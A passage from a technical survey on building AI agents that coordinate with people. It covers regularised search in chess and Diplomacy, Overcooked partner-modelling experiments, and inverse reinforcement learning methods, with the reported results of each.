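| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

For most settings, the agent became both stronger and better at predicting people. The trade-off appeared only when the penalty became small. Between c = 2 and c = 0.5, strength kept rising while accuracy fell below the clone's. The gains in accuracy are modest, but the standard errors are only about 0.1 percentage points. Search also improved the predicted probabilities across all moves, not just the top choice.

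The gains fit the idea that search supplies calculation the clone lacks, since people with more skill and more time presumably calculate more. The best setting added 0.2 points for players rated around 1100, 0.5 for those around 1500 and 1.1 for those around 1900. For the strongest group, it added 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 in games with 15 minutes plus 15 seconds a move, though the second figure is uncertain by about half a point.

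These tests did not include human opponents. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, tested a related system called Allie against people online. Allie learned from 91 million games to predict a person's next move, how long the person would think about it, and who would win. It searches in proportion to the predicted thinking time, so it moves quickly where a person would and looks further ahead where a person would stop to think.

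The full Allie system and versions without this search played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. The full system was on average only 49 rating points away from an even match, a gap at which the stronger player scores about 57%. It came closest to human strength against players rated around 2500, where the versions without adaptive search did much worse. These results show that regularised search can match people's level over a wide range, but an evenly matched opponent is not necessarily a good partner.

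### Learning how much people calculate

In piKL and tree search, the designer chooses how far the agent should follow its calculations. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) describes a system that learns this from human games instead. The system starts from Maia-3, a more accurate successor to Maia presented in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). For each position, Maia-3 proposes the 16 moves it rates most likely, and the chess engine Stockfish scores them. A small network, trained on the moves people actually played, then adjusts Maia-3's probabilities. The network makes no adjustments before training, so it departs from Maia-3 only where it has learned to do so from human games.

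On blitz games by players rated above 3000, this raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 60.1% to 66.1%. To check that the engine was responsible, Carlson trained smaller versions on identical data with and without the engine scores. At this level, the scores reduced the prediction loss, the quantity that behaviour cloning minimises, by 9.6%. The version without them improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%. The engine helped most where the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a tactical error that the player avoided.

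In Carlson's Go results, search improved predictions for professionals by 1.8% in games from 2014 and 2015, mostly before strong Go programs changed how professionals study, and by 2.2% in games from 2025, a difference within the margin of error. This counts against the possibility that search helps only because strong players have memorised engine moves, in which case the improvement would be weak evidence of how they think. For strong amateurs, search made almost no difference.

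The results for weaker chess players are harder to interpret. Matilda reduced prediction loss by less than 1% for players rated 2500 to 2800. Maia-3 may already capture how these players calculate, but the small gain could also be due to limited data, because only the slower games in that range came with engine scores and most of the test games were fast. Below 2500 there were no engine scores, and Matilda did about as well as Maia-3. The large gains come from elite players, of whom only 105 were rated above 3000.

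Carlson also found that, before filtering, between 76% and 98% of the moves in the data for players rated above 3000 came from declared engine accounts or accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules. An agent trained on the unfiltered data would therefore mostly have imitated machines.

Matilda aims to predict people rather than outplay them, and Carlson tested only prediction. *Otter* (2026) improves prediction without search by taking account of earlier moves and the time on the clock. These models could give an agent a better anchor, or a better idea of what its partner will do. Testing whether that helps the agent cooperate requires a game where people need something from each other.

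### What self-play learns in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is such a game. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, a self-play agent that scored slightly below average against people. A player can have more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders on a turn, so one neural network proposes a short list for each player. DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among the listed choices, using a second network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. It then trains both networks on the result and repeats the process over many self-play games. To find moves the first network would miss, DORA also makes small changes to good orders and keeps the versions that do better.

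Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA against agents built from human data. A single human-style agent among six copies of DORA did extremely badly, but a single DORA among six human-style agents also did worse than average. A difference in overall strength would not easily explain both results. More likely, each group had its own way of deciding whom to support and whom to attack, and a lone outsider did badly because it didn't know the group's way.

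In Diplomacy, everyone moves at once, so ordinary tree search doesn't apply. Jacob and colleagues instead used piKL over repeated rounds of calculation. In each round, every simulated player draws an action from its current policy, updates its estimate of what each of its actions would have earned against the others' draws, and recomputes its policy with the piKL formula. The agent plays the average of its policies from all rounds.

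With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against six copies of the clone. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without any penalty and was about 6% better at predicting people. Unlike in chess, search did not clearly make the clone more accurate. But a mild penalty improved the score, which would not be expected if the penalty only kept the agent from its best moves. In a game with several equilibria, expecting others to play like people helps the agent find moves that work.

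### How Diplodocus works

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues combined piKL with self-play training in an agent called Diplodocus. They first trained a clone on roughly 46,000 online games, using only the moves of the top half of rated players. This clone served as the anchor and stayed fixed throughout. The networks that propose moves and evaluate positions also started from human data, but self-play could update them.

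Keeping the anchor fixed matters. Suppose the designer replaced the anchor with the improved policy after each update. If the values stayed the same, k updates would give

π(a) ∝ τ(a)·exp(kQ(a)/λ),

which is what a single update would give with λ/k. Each step would be small, but their total would have no limit.

During training, Diplodocus plays all seven sides. On every turn it runs the repeated piKL calculation, but each simulated player draws a new λ from a fixed set of values in each round of the calculation. A player with a high λ behaves much like the clone, while one with a low λ mostly pursues its own score and finds stronger moves. The networks learn from the resulting games, so Diplodocus gains experience of the positions both kinds of player create.

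One version of Diplodocus, Diplodocus-High, trained with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and the other, Diplodocus-Low, with 0.0001 and 0.1. Both used the same settings in matches against people. On most turns, they predicted the other players' moves with λ drawn from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, then chose their own move with λ = 0.0001. On the first turn, they used larger values, including 0.01 for their own move, to make their openings more varied and more like those people play.

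A λ of 0.0001 is a very weak penalty. Suppose the clone plays one move a thousand times less often than another. A player with λ = 0.1 finds the two equally attractive only if the rare move's expected share of the score is 69 percentage points higher. With λ = 0.0001, the difference needs to be only 0.07 percentage points. The anchor therefore has little direct influence on Diplodocus's final choice. It matters mainly through the simulated players, whose more human replies make moves unlike a human's less rewarding, and through the networks, which have learned from human-like games.

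The training is essential to this. When Bakhtin and colleagues used the new search only during play, with networks trained only to imitate people, it scored no better on average against other programs than ordinary search did. Starting from human data isn't enough to keep an agent accurate at predicting people. Agents that began with the clone but trained without a penalty got worse at it as training went on, while Diplodocus-High stayed accurate and became much stronger.

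### The tournament against people

DORA played its 50 games against people in a 200-game tournament that Bakhtin and colleagues held with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Everyone was anonymous, and the people knew that each game included one program but not which player it was. The other programs were the two versions of Diplodocus and BRBot. BRBot had trained to do as well as possible against six copies of the clone, with no penalty for departing from human play.

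| Agent | Average share of the score | Standard error | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 | 32 |

An average player would get 14.3%. The ranking covers everyone who played at least five games and adjusts for the strength of opponents and for starting positions. The highest-ranked human came second, averaging 25% over 13 games.

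Each agent played 50 games, which is enough to distinguish Diplodocus from DORA but not from BRBot. Diplodocus-High's lead over DORA is 14 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5. Its lead over BRBot is 4 points, with a standard error of nearly 6, so BRBot could easily be as good. Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't clearly separate the two, or show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The tournament is strong evidence that human data helps in this game, but weak evidence about the best way to use it.

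A larger test against other programs gives a clearer ranking. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 29% and 28%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%, with standard errors of about one point. An agent that began with human data but trained without the penalty averaged 15%. However, five of the eight programs in the pool used the same kind of search as Diplodocus, so its model of the other players was unusually accurate, an advantage that may not carry over to games with people.

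BRBot plausibly falls behind because it trains only against the clone, which sometimes makes blunders that a person would avoid, and so it learns to count on them. Diplodocus also trains against players who calculate, so it can't rely on those blunders. If this is right, some of the benefit of regularised search comes from having a better model of people, not from making the agent itself more human-like.

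The share of the score is also an imperfect measure of compatibility. The total is fixed, so a larger share for Diplodocus leaves less for the six people. An agent could earn a large share by cooperating skilfully or by taking advantage of people at the right moment, and its share wouldn't show which.

Bakhtin and colleagues asked three expert players to judge the agents' games without knowing which agent was which. Each expert reviewed seven games by every agent. All three named one of the two Diplodocus versions as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed on which. One rated Diplodocus-High poor at cooperating and said it was the agent they least wanted to work with. Another thought Diplodocus-High cooperated very well in one game but picked fights with everyone in others, and rated Diplodocus-Low poor at cooperating. The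 third rated both versions good at cooperating.

The experts were more critical of BRBot. Two called its cooperation poor, and the third said it tried to signal friendship to every other player at once, which made the signals meaningless. Some of its offers of support also gave away its own position. BRBot had trained with partners that never changed how they played in response to its actions, but people can change sides on the next turn if they receive a confusing signal or lose a supply centre to a supposed ally.

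## Predicting people and responding to them

An agent can use human data to predict its partner's moves and then play the best response to that prediction. On this view, the agent needs an accurate model of people, but it does not have to play like a person itself.

Suppose two players each choose task A or task B without consulting each other, and score only if they choose different tasks. People choose A 70% of the time. A clone does the same, so it succeeds with a person 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, as often as two people would. The best response is to always choose B, which succeeds whenever the person chooses A, or 70% of the time.

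Suppose the data were misleading, and people choose A only 30% of the time. The clone still chooses A 70% of the time and succeeds in 58% of games, while the agent that always chooses B succeeds in only 30%. In general, if people choose A with probability q, the agent that always chooses B succeeds with probability q and the clone with probability 0.7 − 0.4q. Always choosing B is therefore better whenever q is above 0.5, which means the model only has to be right about which task people prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. If the model is wrong about which task they prefer, the clone does better because it still chooses A some of the time.

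Responding to people can mean doing what most of them do. If nine in ten drivers on the unmarked road keep left, always keeping left is safe 90% of the time, compared with 82% for a clone that keeps left nine times in ten.

### How accurate the model has to be

If the model is exact, the best response does at least as well as a perfect clone, because playing like the clone is one of the policies available to it. With an inexact model, the possible loss depends on where the errors are. Let M be the model and H the real partner, and suppose that in every situation M has a chance of at most ε of acting differently from H. By the same argument as for a clone's errors, replacing M with H changes any agent's expected score by at most Δ = εT(T + 1)/2 in a game of T steps worth up to a point each. If b is the best response to M and b\* is the best response to H, then

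J(b, H) ≥ J(b, M) − Δ ≥ J(b\*, M) − Δ ≥ J(b\*, H) − 2Δ.

The agent loses at most 2Δ by trusting the model. The assumption behind this is demanding because it must hold in every situation, while a clone's ε only has to be small in the situations people reach when they play together. An agent that plays a best response may steer the game into other situations, where there are no recordings to keep the model accurate.

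### The Overcooked experiments

Carroll and colleagues compared copying, responding and self-play in five small kitchens. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for different jobs. In Coordination Ring, they have to move around a narrow loop. Forced Coordination separates them so that neither can deliver a soup alone. The fifth kitchen is Counter Circuit.

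For each layout, the researchers kept between 12 and 17 games between two people, each about three times as long as the 400-step test games. They discarded games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could score alone. They then split the remaining games into two halves and trained a clone on each. They could use one clone to train agents, and they used the other as the human proxy in tests. Because the clones sometimes got stuck, a hand-written rule made them act at random after three steps in the same position.

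The responding agent learned by reinforcement learning with the first clone as its partner. In most layouts it practised in self-play first, because agents that started with a competent clone tended to let the clone do all the work. Carroll and colleagues compared it with the clone itself, a self-play agent, and an agent from a population of three that trained with one another. They also compared it with planning programs, which they could run in only two layouts.

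When paired with the proxy, the self-play and population agents scored far below what they achieved with agents of their own kind, and struggled to match even the clone. The responding agent scored higher than they did, and the clone generally came in between. Copying people was therefore better than ignoring them, but the clone still scored well below an agent that had trained with the proxy itself.

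Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent for all five layouts. The responding agent outscored both the self-play and population agents in three layouts and scored about the same as the better of them in the other two. Agent type had a significant effect on score (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the responding agent beat both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01). The 224 degrees of freedom reflect the number of games rather than people, and each person played several games, so the test probably overstates how much independent evidence there was.

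The result also depends on which games count. Many participants got in the agent's way instead of trying to cook, perhaps to see what it would do. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 such games. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = .06).

The study with people didn't include the clone, so it didn't directly compare responding with copying. In some layouts, though, a person paired with the responding agent scored significantly more than two people did, and a clone can't normally be expected to achieve that. This is a reasonable argument that responding would have beaten copying in those layouts.

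Results were weaker where the model or the training was poor. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone modeled people badly, so the agent learned to expect the wrong behavior. In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, the agent learned to leave most of the hard work to its partner.

### Did the agent learn about people or about noise?

The clone behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so it may expose the responding agent to a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that this was the only reason the clone helped and that any sufficiently noisy partner would have done as well. Training in a population should also make an agent more robust, yet the population agent did no better than self-play. The planning programs can respond to any situation, but they also did badly when they wrongly expected an optimal partner.

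The agents' behaviour gives some support to both explanations. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept colliding with people who went the other way. The responding agent often let the person choose the route when it was carrying onions, but kept to the shorter path when fetching soup. It seems to have learned how people share a kitchen, though an agent could also learn to give way by training with a partner that moved at random.

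A population of three is a weak test of robustness. Gessler and colleagues later improved cross-play on Counter Circuit by varying the starting positions rather than using human data, which also favours the noise explanation. To separate the explanations, a researcher could train one agent with a clone and another with an equally erratic partner that had no human habits, then test both with people.

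### How a best response exploits its model

Training a best response means searching for whatever scores highest against the model, and the model's mistakes can raise that score. Suppose an agent compares ten plans that are equally good in reality, and the model misjudges each by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The plan that looks best will on average look about 1.5 points better than it is. A more thorough search increases this overestimate because it examines more plans and finds larger errors.

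In the planning experiments, a planner that knew the proxy's exact policy worked well with it. But when the planner used the other clone as its model of the proxy, the two often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game, even though both clones had learned from games by the same group of people. The planner and the proxy always took their top choices, so no random move broke the loop. BRBot, the Diplomacy agent that trained only against copies of a clone, may have had a milder form of the same problem.

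Testing with a human proxy can hide the damage, because the proxy may share the training model's mistakes. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* reports that on Counter Circuit, a best response to a clone ended up scoring about as well with a proxy partner as an agent trained with a more varied model. With real people, the first agent averaged 54 points and the second 91.

### Training with a model of many partners

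The varied model in that comparison comes from a method called GAMMA. A single clone blends everyone in the data into one average player. GAMMA instead learns a list of 16 numbers, z, that describes how a particular partner plays. One network, the encoder, reads a recorded game τ and gives a probability distribution q(z | τ) over the numbers that could describe the player. Another, the decoder, uses z and the game so far to predict the player's next action. Training increases

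E[Σ log p(aₜ | z, game so far)] − β KL(q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term is behaviour cloning with z as an extra input. The second keeps the descriptions close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so a designer can draw a new z at random and get a plausible player. If the data mixed drivers from two countries, z could record which side of the road a driver keeps to, and each simulated driver would consistently keep to one side.

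The agent plays each practice game with a newly drawn partner and learns by reinforcement learning to score well with all of them. Since 20 to 50 human games are too few to train the partner model reliably, the best version first learns from 100,000 games between artificial agents. The designer then fine-tunes it on the human games and draws z near the average description of the human players.

In the main test, 80 people played one-minute games with nine agents on Counter Circuit and on Multi-strategy Counter, a version with tomatoes as well as onions, where one wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. These are the average scores for the agents most relevant here:

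| What the agent trained with | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| A clone of people | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| A generative model of human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| A varied population of self-play agents | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| A generative model of that population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| The same kind of model, adjusted with human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The last agent did best in both kitchens, but its lead over the agent trained with a clone was significant only on Counter Circuit (the corrected p-value on Multi-strategy Counter was 0.43). A generative model trained on human games alone helped in one kitchen and did worse than the clone in the other, though the second difference could be chance. Variety among the training partners seems to account for much of the improvement. In the last two rows, scores with human data were about 10 points higher in one kitchen and 5 points higher in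 the other. Each difference has a standard error of about 4, so only the first is clearly more than chance.

The method can't supply a strategy that is entirely missing from its data. One population of artificial agents never learned to use tomatoes in the new kitchen. A generative model of that population didn't learn to either, and the agent trained with it averaged only 35 points with people.

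### Modelling consistent mistakes and unusual preferences

A designer with little human data can instead start from what people are trying to achieve. A common assumption, *Boltzmann rationality*, is that people choose a course of action with probability proportional to exp(β × its total reward), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, point out that under this assumption each mistake is independent of the last. In their example, someone takes a slow route to work four days in a row, and the model still confidently predicts the fastest route on day five.

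They apply the formula to whole policies instead:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward. Since a policy covers every day, seeing what someone does today is evidence about what they will do tomorrow. Suppose there are only two possible habits, taking the fast route 95% of the time or the slow route 95% of the time, and the formula gives them prior probabilities of 90% and 10%. The model initially gives the slow route a 14% chance. After one slow journey, Bayes' rule raises that to 66%, and after four it is almost 95%. A model with independent mistakes would still predict 14%.

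Overcooked has far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a network that turns a random vector into a policy, rewarding it for producing policies that are good and different from one another. This needs no human data if the designer knows what people are aiming for. The model then adjusts its predictions to a particular person as they play. Within a single game of under three minutes, it predicted real people about as well as a clone trained on far more data, and much better than ordinary Boltzmann rationality. An agent using it as a partner model also did almost as well as one using a clone, but the partner in that test was simulated. The method assumes that people are usually close to optimal, so it may fail with somebody who plays very badly.

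People may also want something the game doesn't score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. All the self-play partners in the agent's training pool made onion soup, so the agent learned to make only that. When a person who preferred tomatoes started a tomato soup, the agent added onions and spoiled it.

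One method gives each simulated partner a hidden reward, w · φ, where φ records events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and w is a random set of weights. The weights might reward one partner for handling tomatoes and penalize another for carrying dishes. Each partner learns to maximize its hidden reward while a teammate learns to maximize the real score. The designer keeps the partners that behave most differently from one another and trains the final agent with them. This agent scored higher with real people than agents trained without hidden rewards, and participants rated it the most helpful.

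Yu and colleagues also prove that for any fixed human policy, there is a hidden reward that makes it part of an equilibrium. This is a weak result, because a hidden reward that is always zero makes the person indifferent between all policies, so every policy qualifies. The study with people is better evidence than the theorem on whether a few event weights can reproduce what people actually do.

### Adapting during the game

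Training with many partners helps only if the agent then behaves differently with each. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue that a single policy trained with a whole population often learns a compromise that works tolerably with everyone. They illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four signals. Bob gains a point for guessing the number, loses a point for guessing wrong, and scores zero for passing. He learns the right answer after each of the 16 rounds.

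Suppose each number has its own signal and all 24 such codes are equally common. If Bob never adapts, his guesses are right a quarter of the time, so the best he can do is pass every round and score zero. If he remembers the answers, he can pass the first time he sees each of three signals, deduce the fourth by elimination, and score about 13. But learning to use his memory is harder than learning to pass. In the experiment, ordinary best-response training fell behind as the number of different Alices grew.

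Ni and colleagues group artificial partners by how well they play together, train a specialist for each group, and choose a specialist by inferring what the new partner intends to do. In Overcooked tests, all with artificial partners, this method matched or beat a single best-response agent in six of seven layouts when the players could see the whole kitchen.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tested a similar idea with people. Its agent, TALENTS, groups partners into strategy types and learns a response to each. During a game, it keeps a weight for every type. After each of the partner's actions, it updates the weights in two steps:

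w′(c) ∝ w(c) · p(action | c)^η

w(c) = (1 − α)w′(c) + α/K,

where K is the number of types, and η and α are constants. With η = 1, the first step is Bayes' rule. The second keeps every type in contention in case the partner changes strategy. Suppose there are two types, and each action is twice as likely under the partner's current type as under the other. After 100 actions, plain Bayesian odds are 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, and if the partner switches it takes another 100 actions to bring them back to even. With α = 0.01, the odds can never exceed 199 to 1, so eight actions are enough.

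In the study, 119 people each played three four-minute rounds. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both GAMMA and a single best response to the training population (F(2, 166) = 5.76, p = .003). All three agents had trained only on artificial partners, so the study doesn't compare TALENTS with the version of GAMMA that uses human games. With artificial partners, TALENTS did worse than the single best response in Forced Coordination, where the layout already divides the work and working out a partner's strategy helps little. Practising with unhelpful partners had also left TALENTS less skilled at the task.

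Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, train an agent that switches between about six skills as it watches its partner. To stop the skills from becoming identical, they reward each for choosing actions that differ from the average over all skills, as measured by KL divergence. They recruited 30 people and counted the 24 who played with both this agent, IAD, and an earlier agent with switchable skills, HiPT. The average scores were:

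| Layout | HiPT | IAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 80 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 46 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 20 | 35 |

IAD did better in every kitchen, by 30% to 75%. Ahmad and colleagues don't report the uncertainty in these averages, and a gap of 15 points is less than one soup per game. The consistency across kitchens is encouraging, but both agents switch skills, so we can't tell from this comparison how much switching helps.

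### How many recordings an agent needs

When people adapt to each other over repeated encounters, what they do next can depend on everything that has happened so far, so an agent that tries to imitate them needs data on an enormous number of possible histories. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025) ask whether an agent can learn to cooperate from less data.

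The paper's example is an AI assistant joining a hospital's surgeons. Two surgeons perform a series of operations together, each choosing a fast, balanced or cautious approach, and neither initially knows how experienced the other is. The paper assumes that the members of such a population are *consistent* and *compatible*. They are consistent if, whatever a partner does, each earns nearly as much on average as the best single action would have earned in hindsight. They are compatible if any two of them do nearly as well as in an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both. The agent aims to leave its partner about as well off as such an equilibrium would.

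Compatibility alone doesn't make learning easy. For example, members of a population might use a secret handshake. Each member opens with ten actions, each chosen from four options, and the partner must give the one correct reply to that sequence. After a wrong reply, the member stops cooperating for good. There are 4¹⁰ sequences, or about a million, so an agent with 10,000 recordings will usually face one it has never seen. The paper's lower bound implies that in the worst case, any method of learning from those recordings loses, on average, at least 14% of the partner's possible payoff after the handshake. The number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the length of the handshake.

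Consistency helps because a consistent partner can't keep punishing the agent for past actions if doing so lowers its own payoff too much. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues use this in a strategy they call *imitate-then-commit*. The agent copies the population for the first m rounds, then calculates how often each pair of actions occurred. It picks one of the partner's actions, j, at random, with probability equal to how often the partner played it. For the rest of the game, the agent plays its own actions in the same proportions as when the partner played j.

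If the partner always replied with j, its expected payoff, averaged over the agent's choice of j, would equal its average payoff in the first m rounds. A consistent partner earns nearly as much as its best reply would, so its payoff should be close to that average or higher. If the imitation was good and people in the population normally reach a good arrangement within m rounds, the partner is about as well off as it would be with another member of the population.

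The agent therefore needs only enough data to imitate m rounds. With N actions, the number of recordings in the upper bound grows roughly as N²⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾. For the surgeons' three approaches, this factor is 6,561 if m is 3, but about 5 × 10⁴⁸ if the agent has to imitate 50 rounds. The reduction in data disappears if people take most of the game to establish cooperation, and a long handshake takes many recordings to learn even when the population is consistent.

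The result is a theorem about idealised learners, and it depends on the partner adapting once the agent has committed. People adapt like this to some extent. In Cramped Room, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents keep to one route to the serving counter even when a person was blocking it, and people learned to move out of the way.

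## Inferring what people want from what they do

Records of behaviour show what people do only in the recorded situations. To act well elsewhere, an agent may need to know what those people were trying to achieve. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving. Traffic is different on every trip, so an agent can't just repeat another driver's path, but the driver's priorities, such as keeping a safe distance and staying on the road, still apply. Abbeel and Ng propose that the agent learn the person's *reward function*, which scores each situation by how much the person values it, and then use it to work out its own moves. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

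Suppose an office corridor splits in two, with a coffee machine at the left end and a water cooler equally far away at the right end. People go left nine times in ten. Then somebody swaps the machines. A clone that has learned to turn left still does so nine times in ten and ends up at the water cooler, while an agent that has learned that people want coffee turns right.

The second agent succeeds partly because its designer listed coffee as something people might value. The recordings are equally consistent with people liking the left-hand corridor, and an agent that inferred this would make the same mistake as the clone.

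### From actions to rewards

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the person acts optimally and ask which rewards would make that true. Let V(s) be the total reward the person can expect from situation s onwards, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a leads from s to s′. If rewards depend only on the situation, the person's action a\* is optimal when, for every alternative a,

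Σ P(s′ | s, a\*)V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′).

Songhwai Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this condition. V is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so every observed choice puts a linear constraint on them. But a reward of zero everywhere makes both sides of the condition zero, so it satisfies every constraint whatever the person does. To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell look for one that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), they also cap the size of the rewards and favour solutions in which most rewards are zero. These are the designer's preferences, and they can't be checked against the recordings.

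Abbeel and Ng found a way to perform as well as the person without identifying the true reward. They describe each situation by a list of features φ(s), such as which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum w · φ(s). For a policy π, they compute the expected feature totals

μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗφ(sₜ)],

where γ is slightly below 1, so that later steps count a little less. The policy's expected score is then w · μ(π). The algorithm has four steps:

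1. Pick any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights w under which the person outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is below a small number ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, compute its feature totals and return to step 2.

By choosing at random among the policies it has found, the agent can bring its feature totals within ε of the person's totals, μ(H). If the true weights have length at most 1, then

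|w · μ(π) − w · μ(H)| ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ(H)‖ ≤ ε.

The agent does about as well as the person by the person's own standard, even though nobody knows what that standard is.

In a simulated driving test, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced the general style each time. From the careful driving, it inferred negative weights for collisions and for leaving the road. In another test, on a large grid, it needed far fewer demonstrations than a program that repeated the expert's action in familiar situations and moved at random in unfamiliar ones.

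The guarantee holds only in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations. In the original office, an agent that values coffee and an agent that values the left-hand corridor both turn left, so both can match the person's feature totals. Matching those totals doesn't show which reward will still work after the swap, although transfer to new situations was the main reason for inferring a reward.

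### A model that allows for mistakes

People don't always take the best route, so no single reward may make all their choices optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply Boltzmann rationality to whole paths instead, so that better paths are more likely. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a path ζ is

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ))/Z,

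where f(ζ) contains the feature totals along the path, θ contains their weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential form resembles the piKL rule, but without a human anchor policy. Among all the distributions that match the average feature totals in the recordings, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds no further preference between paths. Training raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the recordings than in the model's predictions, and lowers the weight of any that is less common.

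In the office, odds of 9 to 1 imply that coffee is worth about 2.2 (log 9) more than water. Suppose that in a second building, the coffee machine is ten steps farther away than the water cooler, and people choose each half the time. The extra ten steps must reduce coffee's value by 2.2. In a third building, where coffee is only five steps farther, the model predicts odds of exp(2.2 − 1.1), or 3 to 1, even though nobody has recorded people's choices there.

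Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They learned one set of weights for 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and used it for trips to different destinations. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route matched an average of 79% of the driver's route by distance, compared with 72% for the fastest route. Other inference methods reached 75% to 78%. This is good evidence that people's priorities carry over between trips in the same city, though the choice of inference method made little difference to this measure.

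Allowing for mistakes rules out the all-zero reward, because it would make every path equally likely. But some ambiguity remains. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a related model in which the randomness enters at each action, and characterise the rewards that remain possible in a given environment. If π(a | s) is the observed probability of an action, and v assigns any number at all to each situation, then the reward

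r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)v(s′)

produces exactly the observed behaviour. On average, the terms in v cancel between one step and the next, leaving only v at the starting point, which the agent can't change. If the same actions lead somewhere else in a new building, the terms no longer cancel, and rewards that fitted the old behaviour equally well can recommend different actions.

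### Adversarial imitation

An agent may not need a reward if it will always work in the environment where people gave the demonstrations. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) skip the separate step of inferring a reward and train a policy that behaves as if it had come from inverse reinforcement learning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning.

The method trains two networks. One is the agent's policy π. The other, the *discriminator*, looks at a situation and an action and estimates the probability D(s, a) that they came from the agent rather than the person. Apart from a term that encourages varied behaviour, training looks for the policy that minimises, and the discriminator that maximises,

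E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_H[log(1 − D(s, a))],

where E_π averages over the agent's behaviour and E_H over the person's.

Suppose people turn left 90% of the time at the office junction and the agent does so 50% of the time. The best discriminator estimates the probability D that a turn was the agent's as 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 0.36, for a left turn and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83, for a right turn. The agent learns to minimise log D, which is −1.03 for left and −0.18 for right, so it goes left more often. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that D is 1/2 for every action when the agent's behaviour matches people's.

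Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* interprets Abbeel and Ng's algorithm in much the same way. The algorithm's weights act as a classifier that separates the person's behavior from that of every policy the agent has tried so far, and the agent then looks for a policy whose behavior the classifier labels as the person's. Both methods use something like a reward to train the agent to imitate.

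Unlike an ordinary clone, the agent practises in the environment and is penalised for entering situations that people avoid. The penalty encourages it to get back on track after an error, which should reduce the compounding errors of behaviour cloning. But a discriminator that outputs 1/2 everywhere no longer rewards any action more than another. If somebody swaps the coffee machine and the water cooler, the method provides no goal to carry over to the new layout.

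### Separating goals from errors

The cook in the earlier example, who leaves the soup on the stove, may want good soup and be forgetful, or may like burnt soup and never forget anything. The behaviour fits both explanations equally well, but an agent should take the pot off the stove in the first case and leave it there in the second.

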